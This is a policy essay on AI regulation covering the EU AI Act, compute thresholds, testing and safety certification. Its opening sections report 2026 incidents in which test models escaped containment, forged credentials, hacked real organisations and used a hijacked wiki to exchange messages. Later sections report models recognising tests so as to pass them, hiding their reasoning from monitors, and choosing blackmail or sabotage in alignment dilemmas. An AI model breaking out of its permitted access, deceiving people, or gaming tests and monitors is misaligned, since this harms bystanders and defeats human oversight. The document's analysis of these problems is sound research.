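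OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. How dangerous a model is therefore depends on more than its training, and a developer that tests a model without its usual safeguards is choosing how to use it.

OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

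After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

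The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had considered whether it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
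- **An internal research model** broke into another company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to give models the aims their developers intend. That description fits the open internet connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wants.

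Irregular also ran tests in which a misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet. A law regulating how developers test their models therefore needs to cover the contractors who do some of the testing.

Reed and colleagues point out that regulation usually assumes that the people it holds responsible know about a risk and can control it. The Australian government met both conditions with Robodebt. In the 2026 incidents, the organisations harmed were bystanders and only the developers and their testing partner could have met the conditions, so duties on users would not have prevented the harm.

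OpenAI's incident caused much less documented harm than the benefit scandals. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and the case for acting on it depends mainly on what more capable models might do in the same position.

### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. The main model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

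DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology firms, stresses instead that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol looks sound. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, its developer must manage the risks from its development as well as its use, and the EU's code of practice extends this duty over the model's whole life. OpenAI could hardly call a later test of the same model pre-market research. But the unreleased model carried out the main break-in, so the Commission's legal case seems strongest for the less serious part of the incident.

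The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for temporary tests that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data and check whether a system complies. Nobody planned these escapes for that purpose, so the exception probably doesn't apply, even though the phrase might seem to describe an attack on a real company.

### The Commission's inquiries

The incidents all happened before the European Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied for a year by then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers that month, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers. The Commission did not publicly name the developers.

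On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

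Uuk says the Commission asked for more information in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January, so the Commission has not yet publicly decided how far the exemption extends.

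OpenAI has filed an incident report about a different episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reports. The filing suggests that OpenAI would rather report than rely on a disputed exemption, but another company could choose differently.

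### Models used only inside the company

A developer can also use an unreleased model for months, for example to write code, check security or help train the next model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's Act covers a company's internal use of its own AI systems. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so it could cover a developer whose engineers in Paris use an in-house coding agent. Pistillo would exclude systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and testing done before internal use begins.

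The wording is less helpful for the general-purpose models underneath those systems, because the Act's scope clause mentions such models only when a company places them on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties on models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the developer's next product is arguably essential to it, but the recital doesn't specify how close the connection must be.

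Location could also matter, because an American company that uses a model only in California is not using it in the EU. Pistillo considers other ways the Act might apply, such as when people in the EU use the model's output, but a developer would have plenty of grounds to object.

California's SB 53 is much clearer. It expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, whether or not they release them. A research model like OpenAI's would count as a frontier model if its training passed the compute threshold.

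Even when the law clearly applies, a developer has to report an escape that injures nobody only if it involved deception and showed a greater catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's account, the agents forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke attempts to deceive OpenAI. But a company could argue that the episode didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

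The answer could affect when the state learns of a problem. If the forbidden internet access that staff noticed in late May had met the definition, the 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If only the break-in counted, the state would have learned of the problem after the harm had occurred.

### How common each kind of harm is

Robodebt shows that a government can do enormous harm with very simple software, and the 2026 incidents show that a model can attack outsiders before any customer has used it. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how often it does, because people investigate the cases that become scandals and not the benefit systems that run for years without harm.

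Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs as well as the number of breaches. There were six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved the same organisation and the same flawed test, so they are not independent. The models were also attempting hacking tasks without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The rate is therefore almost no guide to the risk from a hospital's notes tool, and it may not apply to another developer's tests either.

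Many incidents probably go unnoticed. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI disclosed one, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not detected the activity. Harm in use can be just as hard to see. Someone who received a Robodebt notice saw only their own debt and had no easy way to learn that the method used to calculate it was unlawful.

Public databases don't yet solve this problem. OECD's incident monitor has two entries for one episode, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), so a researcher who counted entries would count it twice. According to the later entry's AI-generated summary, the models breached four other platforms, but OpenAI reports access to individual accounts on those services and no wider compromise.

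Better data would record each incident once, including near misses, along with any harm it did, the stage at which the fault arose and who could have prevented it. It would also count the decisions or test runs in which the same thing could have happened. The case for starting with uses would be stronger if most serious harm came from badly designed decisions that simple software could make, while the case for starting with developers would be stronger if investigators kept finding tendencies formed in training or lapses in developers' own security.

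Even good data would help little in estimating the likelihood of the worst outcomes that supporters of limits fear, because a society cannot wait for several catastrophes to happen first. For more ordinary harm, the immediate risk is that official counts will be skewed. In the EU, developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents, but providers of high-risk systems will not have to until at least December 2027. Until then, official reports could make harm seem to start mostly in development because developers are the ones who must report it.

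## Whether categories and thresholds catch the right systems

A law can help prevent a harm only if it covers the company responsible. Both the EU's list of uses and the American compute threshold can put duties on a harmless system or leave out a dangerous one. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a legislature that widens a category to cover more dangerous systems usually brings in more harmless ones too.

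### How many systems the EU's tiers cover

In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 business systems using the drafts legislators were then negotiating. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not place the other 40%, which included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

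Those figures are now mostly out of date because legislators later added the exemption for minor tasks. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, most of the systems also came from industry, and the sample leaned towards Germany.

A newer and larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, assessed 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from public sources such as the companies' websites, had a language model classify them, and checked the results by hand. They could not classify 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk, and none had a banned product.

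The institute's figures don't establish its conclusion that the high-risk share is well above what the Commission expected. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the institute counted companies and gave each one the tier of its riskiest use. The start-ups averaged nearly four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 23%. The institute also ignored the exemption for minor tasks, and applying it would lower the count.

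The number of companies still matters to regulators, because a quarter of these start-ups may have to meet the high-risk duties for at least one product. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for a single product in the first year. Wrongly labelling a product high-risk could cost a small firm roughly that much, although the estimate predates the final Act and its concessions for small companies.

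None of these percentages measures how many systems are in the wrong tier. To find that out, researchers would need data on the harm that systems in each tier actually do. *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government notice, reports that the Commission's 2026 review of the banned and high-risk lists did identify a possible gap for AI that generates intimate images without consent. A ban now covers such systems, but it took effect about two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act.

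### Why companies struggle to classify their own systems

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems with an online questionnaire based on the Act. They watched the first 11 people work. Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up survey, and only half felt confident using the questionnaire without help.

Another 67 people used an improved version on their own, and 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether another EU product law required an outside assessment, which can depend on any of about 20 laws. The term "safety component" also confused people because the AI Act and EU machinery law define it differently. Several people in the first group answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, which made a harmless system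 look illegal. The study recorded difficulty and confidence but not how often people chose the right tier.

Small details can change a system's risk tier. As the appliedAI Institute for Europe points out, software that plans shifts based on expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. A program that predicts when factory machines will need repairs may be low-risk, while the same approach applied to wind turbines may count as critical infrastructure.

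A company may honestly misjudge a system's tier in either direction, but its financial interest favours the lower one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose measurements that make a system look safer. The Act doesn't specify how to measure the probability or severity of a harm. For example, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, an employer with 5,000 applicants a year is almost certain to reject someone wrongly. The provider would prefer to report the 0.1% probability for each applicant, which is also correct.

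Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity ahead of likelihood, which would make it harder to dismiss a grave harm as unlikely. But the exemption still lets the provider make the first judgement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

### An assistant with many purposes

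A general assistant is even harder to classify because it has no single intended purpose. Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, and three of them ask it to rank job applicants. If the law classified assistants by their most sensitive possible use, those three requests would give the provider high-risk duties, and almost every general assistant would be high-risk. Classifying assistants by their most common use would miss the three requests, even though they could keep someone from getting a job.

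The law could classify each use separately, which would fit the risk best. But the provider may not know what an employer uses the model for, and the employer can't inspect the model. A provider could forbid using the model for hiring decisions in its terms of use, though employees might ignore them.

Only 12.6% of the 111 generative AI start-ups in the German study were classified as high-risk, about half the share for start-ups as a whole. Generative products may be less risky, but the classification may also miss sensitive uses that the companies don't advertise. For example, customers may upload contracts or CVs to a product whose website mentions only help with "documents".

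### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators who wrote rules for developers avoided the problem of purpose by basing the rules on the number of operations used in training. A developer estimates this number when it budgets for a training run, so it knows in advance which duties it will have. Bommasani and colleagues point out that test results are available only after a model exists, and user numbers are available only after its release. A law that relied on either would be a poor way to impose duties on training.

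Training compute measures danger only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute also doesn't reflect who can use the model or what safeguards it has.

Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Biden administration chose the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, in February 2025.

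By then a new kind of model had weakened the link between training compute and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering. o1 did better when it had more computing power and time to work on a question. This inference compute doesn't count toward a threshold based on training. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and lets it reason for an hour, and another trains one with 1.1 × 10^26 and has it answer at once, only the second model is above the American threshold, even if the first is more capable.

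The smaller o1-mini was an even clearer problem for SB 1047. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Coding skill matters here because it can also help with cyberattacks.

Caputo warned of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when several developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. Pachocki's figures from 2026 suggest that pretraining kept producing better models, so compute remains informative, though it is a less complete measure than legislators assumed in 2023.

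### Disputes over what to count

Developers once spent roughly 99% of a model's training compute on pretraining, so the later stages added little to the total. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that those stages, including reinforcement learning, used 10% to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. SB 53 addresses this by counting compute from the later stages too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder questions. Developers often use one model to write synthetic data, meaning artificial examples from which another model learns. They also restart failed runs from an earlier point and try techniques that turn out not to work. Here is how an invented model's total could vary:

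| Work done | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned part of a failed run | 0.5 × 10^25 |

The first two add up to 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, just over it. If two states with the same threshold disagreed about whether to count synthetic data, the same model would be a frontier model in one and not in the other.

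Future methods could make training compute even harder to count. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator would have to decide whether all that use counts as training. A model above the threshold might also discover a design that lets its developer train the next model with far less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but expect the answers to be technical and quickly go out of date.

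Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one at a fraction of the cost. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. A developer that distils its own frontier model is still covered because of the larger model, but a company that distils another developer's model may not be.

Strict duties would give companies a reason to exploit such gaps. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and spend the rest of its budget on work that doesn't count toward the threshold.

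### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI", which can refer to either the most advanced models of the day or any model above a certain level of danger. Legislators who want a compute threshold to cover only the most advanced models must raise it as training runs grow, but if they want it to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, they must lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce that ability.

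Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. After about 2.1 years it would need fewer than 10^25, so the EU would no longer presume that a model with the capability poses systemic risk. The state laws would stop covering new models with the capability much sooner, because any that needed slightly less computation than the first would fall below their threshold.

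The yearly factor is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |

A growing number of developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that only three models had crossed 10^26 operations by May 2026, with about fifteen more above 10^25. But Maldonado cites projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these projections are roughly right, the American threshold will eventually include many models no longer at the frontier, while still missing models trained with less compute that have abilities that alarmed people a few years earlier.

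Legislators drafting SB 1047 tried to avoid covering too few models, then too many. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it was trained with less compute. After opponents complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. This made the final bill less likely to cover too many models but more likely to miss capable ones.

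Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's AI centre to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The EU's law is closer to this approach because it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the compute threshold. Regular updates make mistakes easier to correct, but officials would still have to decide which of the two frontiers to follow.

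### Why a capability trigger can discourage testing

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This criterion is closest to what legislators care about, and it would cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. But the developer usually has to look for the ability before anyone can tell that the law applies.

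Suppose a proper test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, which would bring duties costing $30 million. The developer's expected cost of testing is $7 million, which is $1 million for the test plus 20% of $30 million. If the developer doesn't test, it pays nothing unless someone else finds the ability. A responsible company might test anyway, but the law would penalise it for doing so.

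Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", particularly because the public now relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. They add that dangerous traits are hardest to measure during training, when those traits may not yet be settled.

A legislature can avoid much of this by separating the duty to test from the duties that follow. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using compute, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. Every developer above a fairly low threshold would have to test, and the results would determine which ones had heavier duties. A developer could then not escape the law by skipping the tests, because skipping them would be a violation.

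Regulators could also look at how many people use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a method for measuring this from the European Commission's research centre. Measuring reach would suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as manipulation or a fault that spreads through many businesses, but it would miss a dangerous model with a dozen users. Developers that let people download their models also may not know how many people use them.

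### Four triggers and three companies

Three invented companies show where the main triggers differ. The incumbent has $40 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI research, and has used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model. The open-weight lab, which lets anyone download its models, has $80 million in revenue and a research budget of $400 million, and used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its best model. The trading firm has $6 billion in revenue, spends $600 million a year on research into general-purpose AI, and used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that it uses only in-house.

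| Trigger | Incumbent | Open-weight lab | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A dangerous capability | Covered if tests find it | Covered if tests find it, and outsiders can test too | Covered only if the firm looks and reports it |

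The incumbent is easy to classify, and the triggers differ mainly in how well they cover its smaller models. Revenue alone would not work as a trigger, because it would also cover supermarkets and oil companies. California therefore combines revenue with compute, which would put the full set of duties on the trading firm and none on the lab.

For the trading firm, the duties may be the bigger problem. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a fall in share prices, so the firm could meet its obligations without addressing the danger that its model might crash a market. If the model only predicted prices, it would not be general-purpose and the state laws wouldn't apply. Financial regulation looks better suited to the danger of a market crash.

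The lab escapes all three financial and compute tests in the table, though its model may be nearly as capable as the incumbent's. Its revenue is a particularly poor guide to its influence. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had to stop accepting subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. It still planned to release the model's weights, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines. A developer may earn little or nothing from that use, however widely its model spreads.

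The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would cover the lab's model if the lab offered it in Europe. Lowering the spending threshold to $100 million would also cover the lab, along with many start-ups whose models are far less capable. A low compute threshold that requires testing, with heavier duties for models that prove dangerous, looks like the best compromise for the lab and the incumbent. It would still miss a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-R1, so regulators would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

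### How long a rule on the largest developers holds

A rule that binds only the leading developers works best while nobody else can match their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

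Other measures give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems.

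The trend is unclear. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so it has widened at least once since then. All these figures measure general ability, and a model three months behind overall could be further behind, or not behind at all, at helping someone make a weapon.

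A fixed compute threshold can treat equally capable models differently even when their developers start only three months apart. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that starts 93 days later needs only about 7.6 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26. The earlier model would be at the threshold in the state laws, and the later one would be below it.

How much this gap matters depends on what the law requires. If a leading developer must refuse dangerous requests, the protection weakens once someone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. If the developer must report new dangers, the gap is the time governments have to prepare. Three months is short for that purpose, about the normal interval between a developer's reports to California on the risks of its internal models and much less than the year between audits in Illinois. Governments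 would get a longer warning if developers reported a danger when they first saw it in-house, since they may use a model for months before releasing it.

Some duties don't depend on the gap. A developer that tests hacking agents needs to contain them whether or not an open model has similar skills, because the danger comes from its own tests. An open-weight release also doesn't always put a company outside the rules. Amazon has far more than $500 million in revenue, so the state laws would cover it in full if it had trained Ergo or any other general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.

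Risk tiers are less affected by the spread of open models. Once the EU's high-risk duties begin, a company that builds a hiring tool on Kimi will have the same duties as one that builds on a closed model, although it may find it harder to get information from the model's developer. A criminal who downloads Kimi will ignore both kinds of rule, so governments have to rely on criminal law and better-protected infrastructure for protection against that danger.

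## Whether a powerful system can be shown to be safe

Putting duties on the right company achieves little if nobody can tell whether its system is safe. Supporters of the limits-first argument believe nobody can yet tell whether the most capable systems are safe, and their case for a cap on training depends heavily on that claim.

To show that a system is safe, someone has to state how much risk is acceptable and demonstrate that the actual risk is lower, in a way that people with no stake in the answer can check. For a tool that summarizes medical notes, a health regulator might accept one dangerous omission in every 10,000 summaries. Doctors would then read enough summaries to show that the tool's rate is lower, and a hospital that distrusted the result could repeat the test.

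A system without this kind of assurance may still be safe, just as a bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

No major AI framework states acceptable risk in measurable terms, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). The paper examines the EU's AI Act, Chinese rules, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the voluntary framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The EU's code of practice comes closer because it makes developers decide in advance how much risk they would accept, but each developer chooses its own level.

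In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl stress that engineering alone can't produce such a figure, because setting one, like setting a speed limit, requires deciding how much danger the public will tolerate.

Legislators probably avoid these numbers because setting one means admitting that the law will let some people come to harm. But without a number, no one can tell from test results whether a tool is safe enough.

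### How a statistical certificate would work

Levy and Perl propose certifying a system in two stages. First, a regulator fixes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Then a tester samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester doesn't need to see the system's code or weights, so an outside body could repeat the test to check the result.

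Their example is software that brakes a car when its camera detects a pedestrian. The inputs would include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The regulator would divide the total permitted risk among these conditions, taking into account how often a driver meets each one.

To test the software, a program called RoMA takes one photograph and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the software's confidence in the wrong answer it ranks highest, such as "road sign" for a pedestrian. Suppose this confidence averages 20% over 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the software makes a mistake if it reaches 50%. The 50% threshold is five standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can estimate the chance of a mistake at about one in 3.5 million without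 having seen one. A second program repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

RoMA's weak point is its assumption of a bell curve, which Levy and Perl acknowledge language models often don't follow, for example when testers add typing errors to a text. Its estimates have still been fairly accurate in such cases. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a model's reliability at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion, so this accuracy would not support a certificate at aviation's standard.

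A very small margin for error also requires too many photographs. Under the formula Levy and Perl use, being 99% sure that the average is within one in a billion of the true value would take about 2.3 × 10^18 of them. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real one.

The method also covers only accidental failures. That is reasonable for a problem like a scratched lens, but people attack general-purpose models on purpose. A random typing error will rarely get past a model's safeguards, but an attacker can try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work.

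### How many tests it takes

A tester can run the system many times and count failures, which doesn't require assuming that results follow a bell curve. If the system fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a system passes all 300, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

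More generally, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n. The number of tests grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

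A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

Computers can run many tests at once, but somebody still has to judge the results. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a summary with the original notes, checking three million summaries would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 doctors. Another AI model could check them faster, but it might miss the same errors the tool makes, especially if both run on the same underlying model.

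Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high, because an assistant that handles a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

### A narrow tool and a general assistant

Testing can give assurance about a narrow tool if the tests resemble the cases it will be used on. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to summarise consultations. Doctors check the summaries for a random sample of 30,000 consultations from the past year and find no dangerous omissions. The hospital can then be fairly confident that next year's rate of dangerous omissions will be below one in 10,000, as long as its patients and its doctors' habits stay much the same. If it opens a children's ward, it will need new tests. It also can't reword one consultation 30,000 times and count each version as an independent test.

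There is therefore a method for assuring the safety of many systems in the EU's high-risk tier, contrary to the claim that nobody can do so. It is expensive, and regulators haven't chosen the numbers that systems must meet.

Nobody can test a general assistant on a random sample of next year's requests, because customers haven't thought of them yet. An AI agent might complete three million ordinary tasks safely and still be dangerous when it has an administrator's password and a task it can't finish, and nobody is watching. Passing tests that never included that combination gives no information about how the agent would behave in it.

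The system may also change after the tests. CFG notes that connecting a model to other software can bring out new abilities, and that fine-tuning can remove its safeguards for as little as $200. A model that keeps learning from its work would gradually diverge from the version that passed.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that testing before release became less reliable during 2025. Models more often told tests apart from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies' tests that year could not rule out that new models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, so the companies released the models with added safeguards.

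Independent testers are still working out how to test powerful AI systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of public bodies from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026. Members were still discussing how to test agents.

### Models that recognise a test

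The 3/n rule assumes a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Anthropic found a clear exception when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently a great improvement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

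Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity linked to recognising a test. When they partly suppressed it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. If the unaltered model had passed 1,000 independent tests, the 3/n rule would have put its failure rate below 0.3%, less than a twenty-fifth of the rate under suppression. A million more tests of the same kind would have made this estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

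The tests were artificial dilemmas and the suppression was incomplete, so the 8% is not the model's rate in ordinary use either. But the episode shows that researchers can sometimes detect the problem and partly correct for it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns its internal numbers into a written description and another copy tries to recover the numbers from that description. The better the second copy does, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers, which doesn't guarantee a truthful description, the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

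More capable models are becoming harder to monitor because they can do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Since nobody can test every situation, a developer might try to show that good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to the rest. Researchers call this generalisation, and the evidence on it is mixed.

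Some of the best evidence in its favour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers. They gave Claude models fictional dilemmas, such as discovering that the engineer about to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

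The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the model gave advice. This matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. They think it worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

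These experiments show that good behaviour can carry over. They also suggest that if a law relied on a known set of tests, a developer could train its model on similar cases and get an excellent score without making the model much safer elsewhere.

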